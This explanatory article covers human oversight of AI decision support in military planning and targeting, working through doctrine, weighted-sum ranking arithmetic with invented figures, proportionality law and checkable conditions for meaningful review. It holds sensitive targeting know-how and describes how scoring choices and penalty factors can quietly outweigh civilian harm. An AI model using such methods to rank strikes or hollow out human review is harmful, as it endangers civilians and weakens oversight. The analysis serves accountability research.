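# Human oversight of AI decision support in military planning and targeting

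## How military planning and targeting work, and where AI advice enters

Military decision support systems are computer programs that give analyses, predictions or recommendations to the person making a decision. Armed forces use them to search intelligence, identify vehicles and buildings in imagery, propose targets, match weapons to those targets and draft plans. Human oversight means that commanders, analysts and legal advisers check the output, overrule it where necessary and take responsibility for the result.

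Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace military decision-support tools to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees. Software has since taken on a growing share of military staff work, which falls into two linked processes. These are planning, which determines what a force will try to achieve and by what means, and targeting, which determines what it will strike, when, and with which weapon.

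### From mission to plan

Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), a headquarters starts from a higher command's directive and works out what the mission demands, a step called "mission analysis". Staff officers work out what actions the facts require. For instance, if the seaports can handle only limited traffic, a large armoured force cannot land quickly, so other units have to go ahead to enlarge the ports and planners need alternatives. Where a fact is missing, the staff may make an assumption, but only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. If the assumption later proves false, they need a different branch of the plan.

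The commander then issues guidance, including the criteria for the eventual choice, before the staff develop any options. Staff officers set out what the adversary might do, identifying the most likely and most dangerous possibilities, and develop several courses of action, which are candidate plans for reaching the commander's goal. Each must be complete, suited to the mission, clearly different from the others, and feasible with the time, space and resources available. It must also be acceptable, meaning that the likely gains justify the expected casualties, collateral effects, and losses of forces and resources. NATO gives no formula for acceptability. The staff must adjust or drop any candidate that fails one of these tests.

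Officers next wargame each candidate course of action, playing it against the adversary's possible moves in cycles of action, reaction and counter-action. NATO treats the results as indications of risk and opportunity and warns that they neither validate nor invalidate a plan. The staff then compare the candidates, using the same criteria and weights for each. The commander decides whether the comparison uses free text, words such as "good" and "bad", numerical scores or a rank order. After receiving the staff's recommendation, the commander may accept a course of action, modify it, merge it with another or order a new one, and should explain the choice and the risks it accepts. The staff write the full operation plan only after this decision.

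All this takes time, and NATO advises a headquarters planning in sequence with its subordinates to use no more than a third of the time available before the commander decides, so that lower levels can plan too. Much of the appeal of software is that it could speed up this work. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, commissioned the researcher Arthur Holland Michel to survey the field. His report, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), cites a 2003 experiment in which a tool for developing courses of action cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. That figure does not show whether the plans were any good.

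Software can help with each of these steps. During mission analysis, search and summary tools retrieve and summarize intelligence reports, and mapping tools mark impassable ground or areas that the enemy cannot see. Other programs propose courses of action, or estimate how long each would take, what resources it would use and how many people might die. Simulations can estimate how losing an airfield would affect an enemy's ability to fly. Large language models, which learn to generate text from very large collections of it, can write briefings and draft reports. NATO's caution that mathematical models and simulations simplify reality, and that the trends they indicate are only as good as the figures entered, applies to much of this software.

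### The targeting cycle

American doctrine describes targeting as a six-phase cycle in which some steps may run at the same time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) separates deliberate targeting, which deals with known targets that planners have scheduled or prepared for, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear or change status during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The same general intelligence standards apply to both, although a dynamic target may reach the point of attack with less information on file.

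In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and priorities, specifies which targets count as time-sensitive, and says who may approve what. Software can supply some of the intelligence that informs this guidance, but the commander still sets the priorities.

The second phase, target development, produces the list of targets. Analysts break an enemy system into parts, dividing air defence into airfields, radar sites and missile sites, and an airfield into runways, fuel and munitions. They ask how much each part contributes, how soon its loss would be felt, how quickly the enemy could repair it and how hard it is to damage. Each potential target gets an electronic folder, and regional commands keep a target database, the official record of sites and their military status from which strike lists are built. Intelligence agencies may first vet a candidate by examining what the site is really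 for. The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional and advises commanders to save it for targets that are at high risk of being mischaracterised or may have a civilian use, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. A validation board then checks candidates against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may use weapons.

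Militaries keep a no-strike list alongside their target lists to record protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. The list protects a building only if someone has recorded the building correctly and kept the entry up to date.

Machine learning is most visible in this second phase. Object detection programs, like those in the US military's Maven system, mark possible vehicles or buildings in drone and satellite imagery. Data fusion combines sources; for example, radar may detect an unfamiliar shape on a road, and a camera may help identify it as a truck. Network analysis may flag the person who receives the most calls among a group of suspected fighters as a probable leader. Target nomination goes further and proposes particular people or places to attack, which is reportedly what Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems do. These outputs rest on very different kinds of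 evidence. A camera can show a tank, but a pattern of phone calls supports only an inference about someone's role, which can be wrong because civilians also call fighters.

In capabilities analysis, the third phase, planners work out which weapon would suit the target. In the central calculation, called "weaponeering", specialists enter the target's size, shape and hardness and the height and angle of delivery into a model, which predicts the damage or the number of weapons needed. A related calculation, collateral damage estimation, uses the weapon, the way it is delivered and the proximity of civilians to estimate the risk to them. In many forces, a higher level of command must make the decision if the result is above a set threshold. Militaries have long used computers for both calculations, and both have known limits. Holland Michel notes in the ICRC report that older collateral damage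 tools may miss passing people or vehicles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that small changes in circumstances can make an estimate inaccurate, and they rule out deciding on a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

In the fourth phase, staff officers assign aircraft, munitions and sensors to targets. Optimisation software suits this task because much of it is well-defined mathematics. Each target file now holds the intelligence on the target, several weapon options, a collateral damage estimate for each option, and the calculated chance that the attacking aircraft or missile will reach the target. The commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list of prioritised targets. One formal human decision at this level may therefore cover many strikes, and the commander relies on checks that others made earlier.

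The fifth phase is mission planning and execution. Units find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, a sequence known as the "kill chain". Before attacking, they are supposed to confirm that a planned target still serves the objective and is at the location on file, and to positively identify it. Software can follow a moving vehicle, warn that civilians have entered the area or recalculate the options when a target moves. In the last phase, combat assessment, analysts judge whether the strike worked, whether it harmed civilians and whether to attack again. Image analysis and search tools can also help with this.

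Linking such tools creates a risk that none of them has alone. If one program identifies a threat, a second drafts a plan against it and a third selects the weapon, a mistake by the first affects both the plan and the choice of weapon, and fewer people are in a position to catch it. Holland Michel adds that those who remain would probably be unable to evaluate every part of the combined output.

### Kinds of software and the place of the human

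Older decision support follows rules that programmers wrote. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and a user can check the formula. Such programs work poorly on problems that nobody can reduce to rules. A machine learning system derives its own model from examples. It labels an object a missile because the object resembles things labeled as missiles in its training data. This approach handles messier problems, but the user has no written rule to inspect, and the system may fail on scenes unlike those it learned from. Language models add a conversational interface. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir, which Palantir says combines satellite, radar and social media data and lets users question it in plain English. A fluent answer from such a system may rest on several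 separate models, each with its own errors.

The kind of output a system produces matters as much as the technique behind it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, group systems by whether they describe, predict or prescribe, and note that many do more than one. The ICRC illustrates the range with a single vehicle. One program classifies it as an armoured fighting vehicle. Another predicts with 85 per cent confidence that it is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. An officer can check the classification against a photograph, but checking the recommendation would require examining the identification, the judgement of threat and the choice of weapon separately.

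None of these programs is an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The distinction depends on how a force uses the software, since the same target recognition program could help an analyst or guide a missile. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute this gap to a presumption that such systems leave human judgement intact.

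That presumption depends on having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve before anyone acts on the system's output. (A human "on" the loop supervises and can step in, but the process does not wait for approval.) The phrase describes the person's role but not how well they can judge, which depends on time, information, competence and authority. They may show automation bias, which is relying on machine advice more than its accuracy warrants, including following it when it is wrong. They may also show algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice that is right, or more reliable than the alternative. A high or low approval rate does not prove either error unless somebody also knows which recommendations were correct.

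### Three legal rules

Reviewers of an attack apply three rules of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law:

- **Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
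- **Proportionality** forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions in attack** oblige those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

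Software can help with all three legal determinations, since a wider and faster search of the available intelligence may reveal a family in a building or a safer hour to strike. But it cannot settle them. A collateral damage estimate, for example, does not measure the military advantage that the expected harm must be weighed against in the proportionality judgement. The ICRC holds that people must make these determinations, and that someone who relies on a single system's output to classify an object as a military objective is unlikely to have met the duty to assess all available information.

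### Objectives that collide

Within legal limits, a commander still has to trade one aim against another. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a realistic hypothetical. A system fuses intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, and an analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. The system pairs aircraft with munitions to keep the risk to civilians and friendly forces low. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead, and the one munition available has a larger blast radius. The officers and their legal adviser must weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater danger to people nearby.

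In that one decision, a commander must weigh military effect, civilian harm, speed and scarce munitions against one another. Waiting for a smaller weapon might spare civilians but lose the target. The ICRC points to "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of the tempo, as a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties. But delay can also put the commander's own forces at risk, because an aircraft that stays to confirm what is below gives enemy air defences longer to hit it. A precise weapon used on this target is also unavailable for the next. The American targeting process marks this limit with a "cut line" across the prioritised list at the point where resources are expected to run out.

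A commander's military goals can also conflict with each other over time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a commander who wants to stop enemy flights from an airfield but also wants the airfield in working order after capturing it. The risk of escalation is even harder to include in a strike calculation. Destroying a headquarters may be the most efficient way to disrupt an enemy unit, but it may also bring another state into the war, and that risk may not appear in the target's file.

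## How software ranks options when objectives conflict and facts are uncertain

Software that ranks options needs numbers, even for judgments a commander can make without them, such as weighing a target's escape against the danger to the family next door. Someone has to score every option on every objective, choose a rule for combining the scores and supply a probability wherever a fact is unknown. Each of these choices can change which option ranks first.

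A planning cell might have three ways to attack a command post. Option A is a large bomb dropped from a safe distance, option B is a smaller bomb from an aircraft that has to fly closer to enemy air defences, and option C is artillery fire. Analysts score each option from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on military effect, avoiding civilian harm, and the safety of their own forces. The figures in this example are invented, but published planning tools use the same kind of arithmetic.

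### Weighted sums

The usual method is the weighted sum. The staff give each objective a weight, which is a number for how much it counts, and the program multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are an option's three scores, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the staff choose effect-heavy weights of 0.5 for military effect, 0.3 for avoiding civilian harm and 0.2 for own-force safety. Option A then scores (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.71, and B scores 0.69. With balanced weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, B ranks first with 0.70 to A's 0.66.

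| Option | Military effect | Avoiding civilian harm | Own-force safety | Total, effect-heavy weights | Total, balanced weights | Lowest single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | **0.71** | 0.66 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.69 | **0.70** | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.6** |

Option A scores 0.2 better than option B on military effect and 0.2 better on own-force safety, but 0.4 worse on civilian harm. A therefore ranks first if the weight on civilian harm is below one third, and B ranks first if it is above, however the staff divide the remaining weight. Raising that weight from 0.30 to 0.35 changes the ranking, yet few officers could explain why 0.30 was right and 0.35 wrong.

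A weight also means little unless the reader knows the scale behind the score. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper on planning software at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, observes that people struggle to interpret weights partly because the objectives' units and scales affect the result. Suppose a civilian score of 1 means no expected deaths and 0 means 20. A's score of 0.4 then means 12 deaths, and B's 0.8 means 4. If an engineer stretches the scale so that 0 means 40 deaths, the same forecasts score 0.7 and 0.9. A now scores higher than B under both sets of weights, 0.80 to 0.72 and 0.78 to 0.74, although the weights and forecasts haven't changed.

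NATO also permits staff to compare plans by rank order, which ignores the size of the gaps between them. If the staff rank only A and B, A stays ahead until the civilian weight reaches one half. Army Chemical Review, a US Army professional journal, gives a similar example with two courses of action, where the lowest total wins. The first plan is better on the most important criterion and the second is better on everything else. If the top criterion has a weight of 6, equal to all the other weights combined, both plans total 18 and the staff recommend the first because it is better on that criterion. If the weight is 5, the first plan totals 17 and the second totals 16, so the staff recommend the second. The journal warns commanders not to rely on the matrix alone, because its inputs are largely subjective.

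### The Pareto set and hard limits

Before anyone chooses weights, planners can discard any option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, option x is discarded if some option y has sᵢ(y) ≥ sᵢ(x) for every objective i, and sᵢ(y) > sᵢ(x) for at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto set. All three strikes belong to it because A scores best on military effect, B scores best on civilian harm, and C scores better than A on civilian harm and better than B on own-force safety.

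Yet C cannot rank first under any positive weights. The average of A's and B's scores is (0.8, 0.6, 0.6), which equals C on two objectives and exceeds it on military effect. The average of A's and B's weighted totals is therefore higher than C's total, so at least one of them always outranks C.

Mathematicians know this weakness well. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), an engineering paper, states the theorem that positive weights always pick a member of the Pareto set, but adds that in many applications some members cannot be found with any combination of weights. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes an extreme case with two objectives, in which the set curves inwards and a weighted sum finds only the options at its two ends. A weighted sum can therefore miss a middling compromise like C, which a cautious commander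 might well prefer.

Other rules can select C. One is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest. C's lowest score is 0.6, against 0.5 for B and 0.4 for A. This rule also depends on the scales, because it treats 0.5 on own-force safety as directly comparable with 0.5 on civilian harm.

Planners can also set hard limits, which are minimum scores that an option must reach whatever its other merits. A minimum of 0.5 on civilian harm rules out A. Adding a minimum of 0.55 on own-force safety rules out B, which leaves C. With weights, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for a loss on any other. Planners can also put the objectives in strict order and use the second only to break ties on the first. If civilian harm comes first, that rule selects B.

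### When a fact is missing

Now suppose that A's civilian score is 0.8 if the building next to the command post is empty and 0 if people are inside.

The standard approach is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the result of each possibility by its probability and adding the products. If p is the chance that the building is empty, A's expected total under the effect-heavy weights is 0.59 + 0.24p. B's total is 0.69, so A scores higher only if p is above 0.10 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.42. Under the balanced weights, p has to exceed 0.625. If an analyst estimates an even chance, the software therefore ranks A first under the effect-heavy weights and B first under the balanced weights, and the analyst may never have seen which weights were used.

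An even chance also gives A an expected civilian score of 0.4, the figure in the table above. A score of 0.4 could therefore mean moderate harm that is almost certain, or an even chance of either little harm or the worst result on the scale. A commander may feel very differently about these two cases.

If the building is empty, A is at least as good as B and C on every objective, so the weights don't affect the choice. If it is occupied, B ranks first under both sets of weights. Learning whether the building is occupied would therefore help the commander more than settling the weights. With even odds and effect-heavy weights, a commander who could look first, then use A on an empty building and B on an occupied one, would expect a total of 0.76 instead of 0.71. A ranking of only the three strikes omits the option of sending a drone to look, which the duty to take precautions may require.

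Some rules rank options without using probabilities. A worst-case rule compares how each option does in its worst outcome. A regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the best option for each outcome, then picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The totals below use the effect-heavy weights.

| Option | Total if the building is empty | Total if it is occupied | Largest regret |
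|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.59 | **0.10** |
| B | 0.69 | **0.69** | 0.14 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

With the same weights and forecasts, the worst-case rule picks B and the regret rule picks A. The regret rule picks A because using B on an empty building loses 0.14, while using A on an occupied one loses only 0.10. A commander could reasonably object that these are different kinds of mistake, because the first forgoes some military effect and some safety for the aircrew, while the second may kill the people inside. Under the balanced weights, the regret rule also picks B.

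### What a reviewer cannot check from a ranked list

A reviewer who receives only "A 0.71, B 0.69, C 0.60" can see that A and B are close but not why. The list does not show that a slightly higher weight on civilian harm would reverse their order, or whether the scale for civilian deaths runs to 20 or to 40. It also does not show what an earlier filter removed. The program may have dropped a fourth option, such as striking at night when the neighbours are away, because it broke a time limit that the commander would have been willing to relax. A list cut to the top two would omit C as well.

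The probability is even harder to judge. An estimate that the building is probably empty might come from drone footage taken ten minutes ago, a general assumption about office hours, or an old database entry. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, showed the danger of relying on old entries. All three sources can produce the same number. A more useful display would give the threshold at which the ranking changes, by showing that option A ranks first only if the probability that the building is empty is above 0.42. The reviewer could then ask for the evidence that the building is empty.

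Chat interfaces add another step that needs checking, because a language model has to turn the user's plain request into settings for an optimisation program. ParetoChat works this way. When Ceyhan applied it to past courier orders, it sometimes mistranslated what the user wanted, so the paper recommends showing users the settings and letting them correct mistakes. An officer who typed "be more careful about civilians" would need to know whether the civilian weight had gone from 0.30 to 0.32 or to 0.40, since only the larger increase changes the recommendation. Tuning an AI to a trusted person's priorities would spare officers from entering weights, but a reviewer would still need to see what the tuning produced.

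### Whether proportionality can be a weight

Civilian harm has so far been one of three scores, which fits the law poorly. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of questions for testing language models on military rules, includes a question about an attack that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The reference answer allows the attack only if it is proportionate and feasible precautions are taken.

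A weighted sum ranks strikes without testing whether each one is proportionate. If every strike under consideration would cause excessive civilian harm, one still ranks first, even though the proportionality rule would forbid them all. International humanitarian law requires each attack to satisfy the rule, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, so a force cannot offset an excessive strike by complying in others.

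The sum can also let the wrong gains offset civilian harm. Under the effect-heavy weights, A gains 0.10 over B on military effect, loses 0.12 on civilian harm and gains 0.04 on own-force safety. A therefore leads by 0.02, but it would trail by 0.02 if its crew were no safer than B's. Lawyers disagree about how far the safety of the attacker's own troops counts towards the military advantage in a proportionality judgement. A programmer who adds the three terms takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without knowing about it.

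Distinction is even less suited to being treated as a weighted factor. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* for the point that, legally, an object either is a military objective or is not. An 80 per cent probability that a building is a military objective therefore expresses doubt about its status, not a partial status as a target.

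The best argument for using a weight is that proportionality involves weighing civilian harm against military advantage. A fixed cap on civilian deaths would misstate the rule, because 15 deaths could be excessive for destroying one lorry but not for destroying the headquarters that directs an offensive. An engineer might instead write the limit as h ≤ k × a, where h is the expected civilian harm, a is the expected military advantage and k is the most harm that each unit of advantage can justify. But k is itself a weight, and no treaty gives its value. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) observes that distinction and proportionality give soldiers little guidance in dilemmas that involve uncertainty and conflicting values. The philosophical paper *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) warns that parameters coded into an AI system can make killing civilians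 seem more or less acceptable. Whoever sets k would be deciding in advance how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify, for attacks whose circumstances they do not know.

Proportionality has to work as a limit, and a person has to judge whether each option meets it before software ranks those that do. Civilian harm still matters among these options because of the duty to take precautions. If option A is proportionate but option B would achieve most of the same effect with far less harm, the commander needs a reason for not using B.

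Software can also turn a limit back into a weight. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes a common technique in which the program multiplies an option's total by a penalty factor between 0 and 1 when the option breaks a constraint. If A broke a civilian-harm limit and received a factor of 0.98, its total would fall to 0.696 and it would still rank above B, at 0.69, even though the interface might call the limit a constraint.

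### How published plan generators choose

Secrecy makes it hard to assess most military planning systems, as Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. Public methods tend not to score civilian harm separately.

That is true even of a method meant for human staff. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired US Army major, tells planners to compare courses of action on two to four of the biggest risks and choose the course with the lowest weighted total. Risks to the mission always carry more weight than risks to the force, but how much more is "completely at the planner's discretion". Brender advises against including anything planners cannot count, such as public sentiment. Brender also says the method does not address acceptability, so a staff using it would have to consider collateral effects on civilians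 separately.

The system that Park and colleagues propose for the South Korean military would simulate each plan against the enemy's most likely course of action. It would compare the plans on criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, then select the one most likely to succeed. A plan that does well against the enemy's most likely course of action may fail badly against the most dangerous one. The design includes hospitals as features in its terrain analysis, but not among the main criteria for choosing a plan. The designers want the system to explain its predictions and show at which phase each plan gains or loses. They report no trial of the proposed architecture.

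Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, built and tested a plan generator at Zhengzhou University in China. Its language-model agents search for routes, estimate the success, losses and time of each, and write a timed sequence of actions for bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker then returns any plan that breaks limits on resources, timing or the logic of its actions. These are true hard limits, but they ensure only that the simulator can execute the plan. The final ranking uses a weighted sum:

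Plan quality = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation from the planned route

The λs are weights, and cost combines friendly losses with ammunition used. No term in the formula represents civilians.

The tests also show how much the results depend on the treatment of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues ran plans in an easy and a difficult setting, and reported both the average success rate and the lower of the two rates, as a worst-case measure. Plans from the language models Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged about 49 per cent, but their lower rates were 48 and 44 per cent respectively. The choice of simulated enemy mattered far more. In the easy setting, plans from Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded 67 per cent of the time when GLM-5 played the enemy, but only 4 per cent of the time when the enemy was a model trained to predict the attackers' movements. A commander who saw only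 "67 per cent chance of success" would not know that the figure depended on a weak opponent.

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark whose weights anyone can inspect. It scores a plan as 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. Across 50 invented scenarios, the researchers generated eight possible enemy plans at a time, of which an average of only 2.16 were in the Pareto set. The choice of plan still depended on the weights. When the selection rule also rewarded features drawn from US Army doctrine, the chosen enemy plan changed in 56 per cent of scenarios, while the quality score fell by just 0.041. Letting the enemy pick the best of eight plans, instead of using a single one, cut the friendly side's win rate in a simplified wargame from 92 to 82 per cent.

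These percentages describe simple programs that sample plans at random in a synthetic world, so they are weak evidence about real operations. A bug that Vidra and colleagues found during development is more widely relevant. Their software recorded how each scenario was framed, but the framing did not affect the plans. They noticed this because they could inspect the scenario data, the plans and the scores separately. A user who saw only the final ranking could not have done so. The US Air Force's trials of AI-written battle plans provide evidence closer to practice.

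### A simulated proportionality assessment

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a person and an AI assessing proportionality together. In their scenario, a cyberattack would shut down a coastal city's air-defence network for 60 minutes so that aircraft could enter. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. Over a one-hour planning window, the model tracks six quantities: the person's expertise, mental workload and trust in the AI; the AI's competence and authority; and their shared awareness of the situation.

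Each quantity rises or falls according to an equation. For the AI's authority, U, the rate of change is:

dU/dt = 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ

Maathuis and Cools initially set trust (T) at 0.40, shared awareness (S) at 0.25 and uncertainty about the environment (σ) at 0.35. They chose these values and the equation's multipliers for a hypothetical case. No officers took part, and the model used no data from real assessments.

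In the first half-hour, the person and the AI learn from each other and the proportionality score stays slightly above zero. Trust then collapses, the AI loses authority, and the estimated military advantage turns negative while the expected collateral damage remains high. The score is positive for only 44 per cent of the window. Maathuis and Cools treat this as failing the legal test, so the team would have to delay, abandon or replan the attack. They consider the model effective partly because it reproduces expected behaviour, such as withdrawing authority from the AI under uncertainty. But the equation for authority already contains that behaviour, so seeing it in the results does not independently confirm the model.

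A more basic problem with the 44 per cent figure is that military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so it falls when trust in the AI falls. In law, the advantage of this attack would come from disabling the air defences, and the planners' loss of trust in their software would not reduce it.

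## What human review must include to be meaningful

Requiring a person to approve a ranked list of strikes is a safeguard only if that person could realistically refuse. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different answer and enforce it.

Witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, argues that anyone monitoring such systems must check how good the oversight is, as well as whether it formally exists. States have not agreed on what good oversight requires, but recent proposals point to five conditions, each of which an inspector could check: enough time, information from outside the system, an understanding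 of the system's limits, authority to refuse, and a manageable workload.

### Enough time

The time needed for meaningful review depends on the attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), US field artillery officer Megan Ezekannagha discusses fire against enemy guns, which may move soon after firing. The law allows commanders to take fewer precautions when they have less time, provided they act in good faith. More precautions are expected before a planned strike.

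Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that a force that shortens its own timetable by choosing faster software should not be able to cite lack of time to excuse skipping checks. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) asks forces to build pauses for tactical patience into work that uses AI.

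Software can log when a reviewer opens a file and when they decide. An inspector could then compare review times for easy and hard cases, and for quiet and busy hours. If a tank in an empty field and a flat in an occupied block both take 40 seconds, the reviewer is probably not doing the extra work the flat requires. But a log shows only how long the file was open, so it also helps to know whether reviewers ever asked for a new image and whether the strike was held until it arrived.

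### Information from outside the system

Reviewers who see only the system's summary, its confidence score and the pictures it selected can check little more than whether these are consistent with each other. The ICRC says users must cross-check an output against all other reasonably available intelligence.

An analyst who checks a target on a second system may still be relying on the same source. Suppose a program labels a building a barracks because of an old database entry, and an analyst confirms the label on a map that draws on the same database. The file now appears to contain two pieces of evidence, but both come from one entry. Ezekannagha quotes better checks from the US *Law of War Manual*, such as identifying the target visually from a drone, reviewing approved targets again at reasonable intervals, and confirming the target during the attack.

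To test this condition, an inspector could sample approved files and trace each decisive fact to its source and date. The important figure is the share of files in which at least one decisive fact came from a source the system had not used.

Reviewers also need a way to find out what the software omitted. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note that software that prioritises targets influences which ones its user sees and focuses on. A second team could work from the raw intelligence without the software's target list, and reviewers could compare the results.

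### An understanding of the system's limits

A reviewer needs to know what data a model uses, how old the data are, where developers tested the model and what makes it fail, but doesn't need to follow its mathematics. The ICRC wants developers to record the limits of their testing and show them to users, including whether they tested the system only in simulation. Ezekannagha wants training to cover the signs of flawed or incomplete inputs and what to do about them.

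Even a well-trained reviewer cannot judge a score without knowing what went into it. Human Rights Watch points out that a system may be opaque because nobody can read the model's reasoning, its data are classified, its supplier keeps trade secrets, or nobody wrote the documentation. Institutions could fix some of these problems.

A certificate of attendance is weak evidence that someone understands a system. A better test would give reviewers a mix of ordinary cases and cases outside the conditions the system was tested in, such as snow-covered vehicles for a program trained on desert images, and have them identify which outputs they distrust.

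### Authority to refuse without penalty

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a general framework for overseeing AI systems, distinguishes a person's authority to intervene from their willingness to do so. It also covers whether intervening is practical, given the effort, delay and cost. For example, a reviewer may have a "reject" button but have to write a page of justification for each rejection, while approval takes one click.

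The refusal must also affect the outcome. Ezekannagha argues that if operators cannot edit or override a system-generated fire command, the system is effectively making the legal determination, even if a human formally authorises the attack. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) similarly call for humans to have the authority to override or question recommendations, particularly when time is short.

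Military staffs are hierarchies, so a superior will sometimes overrule an analyst who objects to a recommended target. A workable rule would stop the strike until a named superior had considered the objection and recorded a reason for going ahead. An inspector could look at past objections, who overruled them, and what happened afterwards to the analysts' performance ratings and postings. An absence of objections could mean that the recommendations were good or that analysts were afraid to object. Exercises that include deliberately bad targets would help to show which.

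### A workload within human capacity

Human Rights Watch says that a system must not exceed its users' mental capacities in speed or scale. A large target list can quickly use up the time available for review.

Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours and always has ten reviewers on duty, which takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular force. Ten people on duty for 1,440 minutes provide 14,400 person-minutes, so each target gets 14.4 minutes if one person handles it alone. More generally:

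t = (1,440 × R) ÷ (N × k)

Here t is the number of minutes each reviewer has for a target, R is the number of reviewers on duty, N is the number of targets per day and k is the number of people who review each target.

If two people check every target independently, each has 7.2 minutes per target. If some of the ten people are lawyers who spend five minutes on each target, the legal check takes 5,000 person-minutes, equivalent to about three and a half of the ten working without a break. That leaves 9.4 minutes per target for a single reviewer, or 4.7 minutes each for two.

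The last column of the table assumes that breaks, handovers and waiting for data take up a quarter of each shift.

| Checks on each target | Minutes per reviewer, no time lost | Minutes per reviewer, a quarter of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Two independent reviewers | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| One reviewer and a five-minute legal check | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| Two independent reviewers and a five-minute legal check | 4.7 | 2.9 |

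Adding a safeguard without adding staff leaves less time for the other checks. A second reviewer may still be worth having, but two hurried people looking at the same summary may make the same mistake.

Averages can also mislead. If 100 difficult targets need an hour each, that leaves 9.3 minutes of one reviewer's time for each of the other 900, even with no time lost and no legal check. If half the targets arrive within six hours, the time for each falls to 7.2 minutes in that period. Giving every target an hour would require having 42 reviewers on duty or limiting the original ten to 240 targets a day. At 20 seconds per target, the pace that Human Rights Watch cites from press reports about Gaza, one person could approve all 1,000 in about five and a half hours.

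This does not prove that 14.4 minutes is too short. Software may have assembled a file that would have taken an analyst hours, letting the reviewer concentrate on the doubtful points. The missing figure is the share of errors that reviewers catch at a given pace. A force could measure it by inserting files with known mistakes during exercises and comparing catch rates at different speeds and at the start and end of a shift.

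### Reviewing weights, thresholds and data before operations

The five conditions so far concern the review of one recommendation at a time. Oversight can also happen earlier or later. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes oversight during a system's design, operation and inspection. In targeting, design-stage oversight covers the objective weights used to rank strikes, the threshold for nominating a target, and the age and origin of the data.

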